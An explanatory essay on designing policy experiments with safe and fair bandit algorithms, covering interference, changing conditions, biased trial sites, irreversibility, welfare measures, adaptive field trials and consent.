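Wager and Xu offer a way to experiment even when everyone affects everyone else. They start from a problem that Heckman and colleagues described in 1998. A small trial of a college tuition subsidy shows how many more people would enrol if graduates' wage advantage stayed the same. But if everyone gets the subsidy, there are more graduates, their wage advantage shrinks, and enrolment rises by less. In one case Heckman and colleagues discuss, ignoring this effect makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten.

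Wager and Xu combine tiny random changes with a model of the market. In their main example, a platform randomly raises or lowers each supplier's payment slightly. The changes roughly cancel, so total supply barely moves. Comparing suppliers then shows how they respond to payment when competition stays the same, and the model converts this into the effect of changing everyone's payment.

Suppose a 1% raise makes a supplier 2 percentage points more likely to take part, but each extra point of total participation leaves less business for everyone and lowers participation by half a point. If all suppliers get the raise, total participation rises by x points, where

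x = 2 − 0.5x,

so x is 1.33 instead of 2. The platform can then adjust all payments slightly in the better direction and repeat the process.

This approach suits a cautious planner, because nobody's treatment changes much and the total loss from experimenting grows more slowly than the number of people. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) uses similar modelling to separate a policy's direct effect on the people who receive it from its indirect effect through market prices. But the approach works only if people affect one another through a few quantities, such as total supply or traffic congestion, and the model describes those effects correctly. It also can't evaluate a new kind of programme, since its experiments only adjust a payment that already exists.

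Viviano and Rudder (2020), in *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference*, do without a market model by comparing large, similar districts. Suppose the planner trains 52% of job seekers in one district and 48% in another, and the average outcomes are 0.51 and 0.50. Dividing the 0.01 difference in outcomes by the 0.04 difference in training rates gives a slope of 0.25, so training another ten people in every hundred should raise the average outcome by about 0.025. This estimate includes every effect that people in a district have on one another.

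They tried the method with an organisation that sends weather forecasts to farmers in Pakistan, in an experiment with over 250,000 farmers in 25 counties. In a survey, 80% of farmers said they shared weather information with others. When about half the farmers received forecasts, sending them to more people made farmers' beliefs about the weather more accurate. Once about 70% received them, sending more brought almost no further gain, and stopping there could save roughly a million dollars a year in a nationwide programme.

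Viviano and Rudder also proved regret bounds for repeating such comparisons over several waves. The bounds assume that each increase in treatment brings a smaller gain than the last. The main results also assume that districts respond in the same way to a change in policy, that nothing spills over between them and that one wave doesn't affect the next. The planner's colleges could violate all of these assumptions, since teachers who leave in one wave are missing in the next and may move to another district.

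### When people and conditions change

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's behaviour depends on the policy they live under, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The usual example is inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, so it seemed that a government could create jobs by allowing more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they take it into account when setting wages, and the gain in jobs disappears.

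The same can happen to the planner's programmes. A training certificate might impress employers when one applicant in a hundred has it but matter little when half do. Teachers might tolerate an exhausting timetable for a one-year trial but resign if it became permanent. An option's mean then depends on how widely and how long the planner uses it, so repeating the small, temporary version doesn't reveal what the large, permanent one would yield.

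Conditions also drift for reasons unrelated to the policy. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) explains that old observations may be out of date, but discarding them leaves more noise in the estimates. Suppose each programme's mean can drift by 0.001 a round, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the planner tries all five programmes equally often. If the planner uses the last 100 rounds, noise causes a typical error of 0.22 and drift can add 0.05. With the last 500 rounds, the figures are 0.1 and 0.25. No number of rounds brings their sum below about 0.26, so the planner may never reliably detect an advantage of 0.1, however long the experiment runs. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes that worst-case bounds against a changing best option aren't possible without further assumptions, so it assumes a limit on how much conditions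 can change.

*Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits* (Mukherjee, 2022) adds the conservative constraint to a model in which the means of the alternatives and the baseline stay fixed for a while and then jump at unknown times. The algorithms check their budget much as Conservative UCB does, but they also compare older results with newer ones. When the confidence intervals no longer overlap, they detect a change, discard the old results and start again. An extra regret of order log T/(αμ0) therefore recurs after every change.

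The regret proof requires changes to be far enough apart for the algorithm to detect them. With Mukherjee's constants and a 1% error probability, the proof allows more than 220,000 rounds for detecting a change of 0.1 in the planner's programmes, and the gap between changes must be at least twice as long. Until the algorithm detects a change, its safety check relies partly on results from the old conditions. In simulations with three changes in 8,000 rounds, the algorithms did about as well as unconstrained ones, but α was 0.7, so they were only required to keep 30% of the baseline's reward.

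Limits on harm are also harder to meet when the harms change. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, cite a 2009 proof by Mannor and colleagues that if the harms can change arbitrarily, no learner can guarantee that both regret and total excess harm grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The 2026 paper's own bounds weaken gradually as the harms change more. Let C be the distance between the options' expected harms and a fixed set of values, summed over all rounds. If the learner sees only the results of its own choices, total excess harm is at most of order √T + C and regret is at most of order √T + C√T.

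If the average departure is 0.001 a round over 10,000 rounds, C is 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on excess harm is then 110, but the bound on regret is 1,100, which is more than the planner would lose by never experimenting. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) describes the problem of changing conditions as "still under-explored" for safe searches like SafeOpt.

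### Late results and an unusual baseline

The French job-search study also shows why the timing of results matters. According to J-PAL, people offered help had lost their advantage after twelve months. A learner that updated its choices on the eight-month results would have given more people the programme just as its benefit was vanishing. Waiting for longer-term results avoids this mistake, but then the much weaker bounds for delayed feedback apply.

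Not knowing the baseline's value is a smaller problem, provided the value stays the same. Kazerouni and colleagues found that this uncertainty doesn't change the rate at which regret grows. But a planner can easily misjudge the value from one unusual year. *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), by the psychologist Donald Campbell, gives an example. Connecticut began a crackdown on speeding after 324 people died on its roads in 1955. When deaths fell to 284 the next year, the governor said the crackdown had worked. But 1955 had been an exceptionally bad year, so deaths would probably have fallen anyway. A planner who took 1955 as the baseline would have set far too easy a standard for the new policy. Campbell looked at a longer run of years and at neighbouring states. A planner with many districts could measure a changing baseline in the same way.

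### Which districts take part

That comparison works only if the trial districts resemble the others. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied how China's government chooses trial districts. They used 19,812 official documents to identify 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. The central government usually tries a policy in a few places, sometimes in several waves, before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. The average experiment lasted 2.25 years, and 53.9% became national policy.

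China's planning authority says trial sites should be fairly representative. Yet in 80.7% of the experiments, the sites were richer on average than the places that didn't take part. In about half of the experiments, the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and Yang trace nearly half of this bias to conflicts of interest within the government. For instance, local politicians with good promotion prospects were more likely to take part, and ministers favoured places where they had connections.

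Local governments also tried harder during a trial, spending about 5% more in the relevant policy area. Wang and Yang found no such increase elsewhere when the policy went national. The central government didn't fully allow for such advantages. When a windfall from land sales doubled a trial county's land revenue, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's quality.

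One experiment gave counties more control over their finances, starting with richer counties and later moving to poorer ones. The richer counties grew faster as a result, while the poorer ones did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that extending the reform to the whole country would have produced no net gain. The government never extended it, but if the experiment had stopped after the early waves, the reform would have looked much better than it was.

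For a bandit algorithm, a programme with extra money in a rich district is a different option from the same programme with ordinary funding in an average district. More trials with extra money in rich districts only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Choosing sites by lottery would remove the selection bias, but local officials might still make a special effort. Selection isn't always this strong. Wang and Yang cite research that found little of it among American states that adopted policies early, or in trials of cash transfers and small loans.

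### Small steps and the way back

A planner who discovers that a trial misled them needs to be able to return to the old policy. China's one-child policy shows that withdrawing a rule can leave its effects in place. The government introduced the policy around 1980 and allowed all couples two children from 2016. Official figures show about 17.9 million births in 2016 and 9.6 million in 2022. The cost of raising children and other pressures contributed to the fall. But ending the rule couldn't reverse its effect on earlier births, and many of the people who would have been born without it would by then have been old enough to have children.

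The risk of irreversible mistakes is one reason to prefer small reforms. Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal social engineering" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), on the grounds that a mistake in reforming one institution does limited damage and is fairly easy to correct. Rebuilding a whole society changes so many things at once that nobody can tell which of them caused a failure.

Campbell added a method for learning from such reforms, in which governments try them, measure the results, and then keep, change or drop them. When there weren't enough places for everyone, he recommended a lottery. He thought the main obstacle was political, because officials who have promised that a reform will work can't risk an honest test. He advised them to commit to solving the problem instead, and to say in advance that they would try something else if the reform failed. Evidence from China suggests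 that this is hard. Wang and Yang report that the government explicitly cancels few failed policy experiments and usually just stops expanding them.

Critics answered that small steps favour the status quo. In 1964 Yehezkel Dror, responding to Charles Lindblom's similar defence of gradual policymaking, argued that this approach suits only societies whose present policies are broadly satisfactory and whose problems change slowly. The formula for extra regret supports his point about present policies. If the planner's current programme yielded 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the best still yielded 0.6, the extra regret at α = 0.1 would rise from about 67 to 490.

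Some reforms also can't be made in small steps. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in 1967, and could hardly have tested the change on a tenth of its drivers first. Even small steps can add up to permanent damage, as with the programme that drove away a few teachers each round.

### What survives in a district-level design

Suppose the planner assigns programmes to the 200 districts by lottery, keeps some districts on the current programme throughout, and waits for reliable results. The conservative constraint is then the part of the model that applies best, at least to the national total. The districts on the current programme show what the baseline yields each year, so the floor moves with recessions and slow drift instead of depending on an old estimate.

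However, the harm must stay in the trial districts. At α = 0.1, the planner may lose 10 a year across the country, enough for 20 districts to get a worthless programme at a loss of 0.5 each. If each trial also causes a loss of 0.05 in each of two neighbouring districts, the loss per trial rises to 0.6 and only 16 trials are safe. The comparison districts must also be far enough away to be unaffected.

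The guarantee of low regret is much weaker. It depends on the programme having the same effect nationally as in the trials, and displacement, adaptation and extra local effort can each change that effect. The planner can stay above the floor throughout the trials and still choose a programme that works less well than expected when everyone gets it.

An additive baseline guarantee can tolerate drift, but it holds only if the baseline is a lottery and past choices have limited effects on later rewards. A year's results would also arrive together, so the planner would need a version that allows for delay. Even without delay, the learning bound is not very informative at this scale. Ten years in 200 districts give 2,000 rounds, and with 1% coverage √(T/δ) is about 447, while never experimenting would lose only 200.

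A stage-wise constraint that applies separately to each district doesn't allow the 20 bold trials, because good results in 180 districts can't offset a worthless programme in another. Having more districts also doesn't increase how much the planner can give up in each one under the floor that Khezeli and Bitar studied. The planner can still make small changes to the current programme and learn about them faster by testing in many places at once. This works only if a small change never has a large effect.

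Having many districts helps most when damage is permanent. A single society that chooses between the two irreversible reforms of the training colleges has an even chance of staying at 0.1 forever. A planner with many districts can try each reform in one district. The district with the bad reform stays at 0.1 forever, but the others can adopt the good one and get 0.6. The average loss per district is then 0.0025 in each later year, compared with 0.1 if nobody reforms.

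This works only if the damage stays local and appears before the planner extends the reform. An infection might spread beyond its trial district. Damage can also appear too late. Suppose the trial programme is the one that drives away 1% of teachers a year, and the planner extends it to the whole country after five good years. By the time the colleges in the trial district collapse, the other districts have lost 47% of their teachers and are five years from collapse.

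## Whose welfare the guarantee protects

When one district tries a ruinous reform, the average loss across the country is tiny, but that district bears the whole loss. A guarantee on the total permits this because it limits only the combined loss, however that loss is distributed among districts.

### A floor on the average

Suppose the planner sets α = 0.05, so the national average must stay above 95% of what the current programme yields. A new programme suits nine trainees in ten, whose mean outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.505. For the other tenth, perhaps people who read poorly, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The average is then

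0.9 × 0.505 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.4795,

or 95.9% of the baseline. The planner can run this programme forever without violating the conservative constraint. The exploration budget even grows by 0.0045 a round. A stage-wise floor on the average wouldn't help, because the average is above 0.475 in every round.

If the majority gained 6% instead of 1%, the average would be 0.502 and the programme would count as an improvement. A learner with low regret would then adopt it and keep it unless it found something better.

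A separate floor for each group would prevent this, but the planner could need many more rounds to benefit from experimenting. On the earlier rough figures, a planner with α = 0.05 needs about 2,100 rounds before experimenting beats staying on the baseline. If the planner divides 10,000 rounds equally among ten groups, and results from one group provide no information about the others, each group has only 1,000 rounds and none of them gains from experimenting. The planner also has to know which groups to protect, so it can't set a floor based on reading ability if nobody recorded it.

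### A guarantee for every participant

The guarantee can protect each person individually, so that one person's expected gain can't offset another's expected loss. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) studies a system that recommends options to people one after another, like a navigation app that sometimes has to send a driver down an unfamiliar road. Each person's default is the option that looks best beforehand. The system may choose a recommendation by lottery, but only if the lottery's expected reward, given everything the system has learned, is at least as high as the default's.

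In this model, a single trial shows exactly what an option is worth. One of the paper's examples has three options whose values are whole numbers from 0 to 30, 0 to 20 and 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, so their averages are 15, 10 and 5. The first person gets the default, the option with an average of 15. If it is worth more than 10, nobody is ever allowed to try the other two. If it is worth 5 or less, the system can try both.

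Suppose the default option is worth 8 and two other options have averages of 10 and 5. The system can recommend the first outright, but it can try the second only through a lottery between the two. Picking the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 just meets the guarantee, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If the lottery picks the first option and it proves to be worth 9, the system can offer later participants the second with probability 1/4, because 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8.

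Someone who draws that remaining option still expects only 5. A stricter rule in the paper forbids the system from recommending any option it expects to be worse than the default, so nobody would try this one. The strictest rule, which resembles a lawyer's duty to a client, requires the system to recommend whatever currently looks best for each person, so the system has little room to learn.

Even the mildest of these rules can greatly reduce total welfare. Bahar and colleagues prove that with ten options worth between 0 and 10, total welfare can, in the worst case, be more than six times as high without the rule as with it. The ratio is at most 8/7 if the alternatives are equally likely to have any value in that range and the default looks only slightly better beforehand.

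The four alternative programmes average 0.45. If the planner can't tell them apart, no lottery among them matches the baseline's 0.5, so under this rule the planner can never experiment.

The model also assumes that an option has the same value for everyone. The model would protect the trainees who read poorly only if the planner ran it separately for them.

### Giving more weight to the worst off

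Another approach changes what the learner tries to maximise. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, treat each round as a different person and judge the learner by the geometric mean of their expected rewards. The geometric mean of T numbers is the T-th root of their product. Nash regret is the best option's mean minus this geometric mean:

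Nash regret = μ* − (expected reward in round 1 × … × expected reward in round T)^(1/T).

Low rewards lower a geometric mean more than an ordinary mean. In the example with the new programme, the geometric mean across trainees is 94.1% of the baseline, so the programme would fail a 95% test that it passes on the ordinary mean.

The geometric mean is one of a family of averages called power means, which *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) treats as a way to adjust the balance between fairness and total reward. Lower values of a parameter p give more weight to the worst off. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, setting it to 0 gives the geometric mean, and as p approaches negative infinity, only the worst-off person counts. The table shows how much nine-tenths of people would have to gain to make up for a loss to the other tenth.

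| Loss to one-tenth of people | Ordinary average (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half their welfare | 5.6% | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| 90% of their welfare | 10% | 29% | No gain is enough |
| All of it | 11% | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |

The geometric mean therefore penalizes ruin heavily, but it penalizes losing half only a little more than the ordinary average does. Choosing p is a moral decision that mathematics can't settle.

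Ordinary UCB can do very badly on Nash regret. If one option is worthless, UCB's first pass through the options gives one person that option for certain, and the product is then zero however well everyone else does. Barman and colleagues' algorithm begins by choosing at random, so each early participant has some chance of the best option, and later works much like UCB. Its average loss per round falls at nearly the same rate as in an ordinary bandit problem. But with the paper's constants, the random phase would last about 8,560 of the planner's 10,000 rounds.

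A lottery can also look fairer than its results. Suppose each person has an even chance of a programme worth 0.1 or one worth 0.9. Everyone's expected reward is 0.5, so the geometric mean of the expected rewards is also 0.5. But about half of them will get 0.1, and the geometric mean of what people get is about 0.3. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, therefore takes the geometric mean over the options people actually receive. Ghosh argues that a clinical trial happens once, and its patients don't benefit from what would have happened in other runs.

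This stricter standard is impossible to meet if an option might be worth nothing, because a single trial of it makes the product zero. Ghosh must assume every option has some minimum value above zero, although the algorithm doesn't need to know it. The guaranteed regret then shrinks at about the same rate as before. The algorithm tries the options in turn until one has earned a large enough total, which for the planner is about 35,000. No programme could earn that in 10,000 rounds, so the planner would never stop rotating.

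Both versions use each option's mean reward. If a round is a whole intake of trainees, the loss to those who read poorly is averaged with everyone else's results before the geometric mean is calculated. To make that loss visible, the planner would have to count each trainee, or at least each kind of trainee, separately.

### When one group's data burdens another

One group can also be worse off because the learner serves another group as well. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an imaginary town that has two bridges. Of 10,000 drivers, about 9,500 belong to a majority who can use only the top bridge. Of the 500 in the minority, about 475 can use only the bottom bridge, and 25 can use either.

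The algorithm can choose a route only for those 25. The majority's trips soon provide plenty of data on the top bridge, so a rule like UCB sends the 25 over the less familiar bottom bridge. If the minority were alone, most of the data would come from the bottom bridge, and the rule would send the 25 over the top bridge. When the top bridge is slightly better, the minority's regret therefore grows like √T with the majority present, but would stay constant without it. When the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence helps the minority.

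Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of these two results, since it can't tell in time which bridge is better. The loss is small in this example, because the bridges differ by 0.01 when there are 10,000 drivers, so the 25 can lose at most 0.25 between them. Who bears the loss matters more than its size, and here all of the loss from learning falls on the 25 rather than the majority.

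The problem nearly vanishes when people's circumstances vary enough. If a weighted sum of features determines rewards, and those features vary randomly from person to person, an algorithm can always choose what currently looks best and still learn almost as fast as any other. Nobody then has to accept an apparently worse option for the benefit of later people. But this works only if results from one option are informative about the others, so it wouldn't help the planner compare programmes that have no features in common.

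### Whether welfare is a reward

All these rules need a number for each person's welfare. Kitagawa and Rowley assume a utilitarian planner, who adds up everyone's outcomes. They point out that adding a constant to every outcome can change which policy a learner estimates to be best.

The constraint on a share of the baseline is sensitive to this too. A programme worth 0.4 falls 20% short of a baseline worth 0.5. If the planner adds 1 to every score, the same programme is worth 1.4 against 1.5, a shortfall of less than 7%. It would break a 10% limit on the original scale and satisfy it on the new one, although no one's welfare has changed. A percentage limit therefore needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which income has but a score for satisfaction or health may not.

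The geometric mean also needs a zero point, but it doesn't require everyone's welfare to be in the same units. Doubling one person's scores under every policy leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The ordinary average lacks this property, so a planner who uses it has to decide how one person's gain compares with another's.

It may be easier to ask people which of two options they prefer. In the dueling bandits of Deb and colleagues, the learner receives only these preferences. The usual safety test, used in CLUCB, relies on a pessimistic estimate of total reward, but comparisons don't reveal the overall level of reward, because people would make the same choices if every option improved by the same amount. Uncertainty about that level is as large in round 10,000 as in round 1, so the total uncertainty grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The pessimistic estimate may therefore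 never reach the floor, and the learner keeps returning to the baseline. Deb and colleagues prove that regret can then grow in proportion to the horizon, even if the learner is given the baseline's exact value.

To fix this, they score each option by its probability of beating the best one available. The best option always scores 1/2, because it beats itself half the time. The learner then needs to know only how far an option is below the best, which it can learn from comparisons. In their model, an option whose utility is at most c below the best option's has a score of at least 1/2 − c/4.

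Suppose the baseline's utility is 1 below the best, which gives it a score of 0.269. With α = 0.05, the floor is about 0.256, so the learner can show a new pair once it has established that c is at most 0.98. Accumulated surplus would let the learner show a pair sooner.

In their simulations, caution raised regret to 1.39 or 2.69 times the unconstrained learner's, but it clearly improved what people saw early on. Where the floor was 95%, the unconstrained learner's average running score fell as low as 84% of the baseline's, while the cautious learner's never fell below 99%. Where the floor was 98%, the unconstrained learner's fell as low as 86%, while the cautious learner's never fell below 101%.

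Comparisons also don't show how much an option matters to each person. If nine people in ten choose the new training programme over the old one, the model fits a moderately large difference in utility shared by everyone. It would fit the same difference if nine people slightly preferred the new programme and the tenth lost half their welfare under it. More detailed descriptions of the users would help only if they identified the tenth person.

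### Adaptive trials with real people

Researchers have already run adaptive trials, which change how they assign people as results arrive. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice*, compared six ways of recruiting farmers in India to an agricultural advice service, to choose the best one for later use. The recruitment used automated phone calls, according to the trial's registration.

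Their method, exploration sampling, assigns people in waves. After each wave, it calculates the probability p that each option is the best, and assigns the next wave in proportion to p(1 − p). If three options have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, they get about 48%, 38% and 14% of the next wave. Assigning people in proportion to p alone would give the leading option 80%. Exploration sampling assigns more people to the leader's closest rivals because another trial of the leader adds little to the comparison.

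Kasy and Sautmann said that the method was optimal in the long run. In *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*, Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021) showed that this part of Kasy and Sautmann's theorem is false, because with enough options the expected loss from choosing the wrong policy can shrink much more slowly than the theorem implies. They also proved that the method is optimal by a different measure.

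The stakes were higher in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), which tested ways to help Syrian refugees and local jobseekers in Jordan find work. Each participant received a small cash grant, information, psychological support or none of these. The algorithm more often assigned people whichever option seemed to be working for similar participants.

*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,663 Syrians and 2,107 Jordanians each had at least a 5% chance of receiving any given treatment. There were four treatments, so the evidence could not influence a fifth of the assignments.

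The immediate effects of the three kinds of help were close to zero, but Quinn, Caria and colleagues report in their working paper that targeting raised employment by one percentage point, or 20%. After four months, the cash grant had a sizable effect. The algorithm therefore learned from early results that missed much of the benefit. In an article for VoxDev, the researchers report simulations in which a better choice of outcome could have doubled the employment gains of a standard randomised trial.

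The original analysis assumed that one targeting policy was strictly the best. Whitehouse and colleagues dropped this assumption, since two treatments may work equally well for some people. Their estimates were generally more cautious but still confirmed that targeting helped the Syrian participants.

Neither trial limited participants' losses against a baseline. The 5% minimum in Jordan protects the quality of the data, but also guarantees that some people get a treatment the algorithm estimates to be worse for them. The choice of treatments is what protected participants, since an extra phone call or an offer of help is unlikely to leave anyone much worse off than before, whereas replacing someone's training programme could.

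### Participants now or people later

Researchers who treat a trial's participants well may learn less about what to do afterwards. Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022) measured this tradeoff in *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*. They showed each participant one of eight charities and asked how people like them would feel about a $1,000 donation to it, on a scale from −10 to 10. They wanted to learn which charity to show to which kind of person. Before the main experiment, they used data from a pilot with 3,064 participants to simulate several ways of assigning charities.

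| Method | Average loss per participant during the trial | Average value of the policy chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every charity | 5.55 | 6.03 |
| Standard adaptive method (Thompson sampling) | 4.18 | 5.99 |
| Exploration sampling | 4.33 | 6.03 |
| Athey and colleagues' method | 4.44 | 6.10 |

These figures come from the simulations in which people's tastes differed most. Thompson sampling was best for participants, but it led to a slightly worse policy than equal chances did. Athey and colleagues suspect that it stops trying some charities too soon. Exploration sampling is meant to produce good policies, but here it did no better than equal chances.

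Their own method gives every charity a minimum probability of being assigned and, at the end, considers only the four most promising. After 1,500 participants the minimum is still about 8%, compared with 12.5% under equal chances, so the evidence influences only about 37% of assignments. The resulting policy was about 1% better than the one learned under equal chances, and participants' losses were 20% lower.

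Whether participants should bear a larger loss depends on how many people the policy will affect. Compared with Thompson sampling, assigning participants with equal chances lowered each participant's outcome by 1.37 points and raised each later person's by about 0.04. The total gain would outweigh the total loss only if the policy later applied to more than about 37 times as many people as took part. For Athey and colleagues' method, the threshold is about two and a half times. A national programme could easily exceed either threshold, so this calculation lets a large future population outweigh the people in the trial.

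A planner can instead fix the permitted loss in advance and learn as much as possible within it. Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, do this for a learner whose task is to identify the best option. The learner's total reward may never trail the baseline's expected total by more than a set amount, called the regret budget. Results above the baseline replenish the budget. The learner tries all the options in turn, drops the worse half, and repeats until one remains.

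The average loss per trial is largest at the start, when the bad options are still included. Suppose the planner tests the four alternative programmes with a regret budget of 20. Their average is 0.45, so each trial loses 0.05 on average against the baseline. If the planner then drops two of the poor programmes, the remaining pair averages 0.5 and further trials lose nothing on average.

SHPRR therefore gives the early phases a larger share of the budget. At its strongest setting, each phase's share is proportional to the number of options left. The planner could then lose about 13.3 in the opening phase instead of 10, enough for roughly 67 trials of each programme instead of 50. The phase can end earlier or later than this by chance, because the budget is based on actual results.

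Nouli and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems and on real data, including thousands of entries in *The New Yorker*'s caption contests. On one simulated problem, it found the best option in 93% of runs, while an even split of the budget succeeded in 53%. It did worse than a rival on a problem where all the poor options were equally poor, because trying any of them lost the same amount of reward. On some of the real data, the strongest setting used too much of its budget too early, and a moderate one did better.

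The regret budget protects the organisation that runs the trial. It doesn't spread the loss among participants, and allocating more of the budget to the early phases puts more of the loss on the people who arrive first. In the planner's case, up to two-thirds of the permitted loss could fall on them, while those who benefit most come after the trial has ended.

### Consent

People may object to being in an experiment even if nobody expects it to leave them worse off. In 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues published 16 studies on this question, with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety steps, either on their badges or on posters. People often approved of using either version for everyone but disapproved of a randomised test of which worked better.

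Robert Mislavsky and colleagues replied that averaging could produce this result even if nobody disliked experiments as such. Suppose half of people rate the badges 5 and the posters 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3, but an experiment comparing them averages 1 if everyone rates it by the policy they like less. In Mislavsky's studies of corporate experiments, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition.

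Meyer's group then asked the same people about both policies and the experiment. In five studies with 1,955 participants, published in 2020, people often disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. But in 2023 Nina Mazar and colleagues reported that this aversion to experiments didn't seem to generalise. Some people evidently do object in some cases, but the public may not always reject a trial.

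Defenders of trials answer that introducing an untested policy is also an experiment, but without a comparison group or a planned end. Suppose a new programme is equally likely to yield 0.6 or 0.3. If the planner introduces it in all 200 districts, there is an even chance that every district loses 0.2. A trial in 20 districts exposes a tenth as many people to the same risk and shows whether to continue.

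This is a good argument against treating the universal policy as the safe choice, but it doesn't show that the people in the 20 districts have agreed to anything. Voters can hold a government responsible for a policy that applies to everyone, whereas those who lose a lottery may be too few to affect an election. They also can't easily opt out if their district offers only one programme.

A system can get people to cooperate without their informed consent. Bahar and colleagues also consider people who can refuse a recommendation. Their algorithm hides each test among many ordinary recommendations, so that accepting is in each person's interest given what they know. Each person still expects to do at least as well as with the default. But the one person in each batch chosen for the test might refuse if the system told them so.

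Asking openly makes a treatment's effect harder to detect, because some people decline. Kitagawa and Rowley assume that everyone accepts the treatment the planner assigns, but only about a third of the French graduates took up the job-search help. At that rate, if the programme affects only those who accept, the average difference between people with and without an offer is a third as large as the effect on those who accept. Detecting it takes about nine times as many people as it would if everyone accepted.
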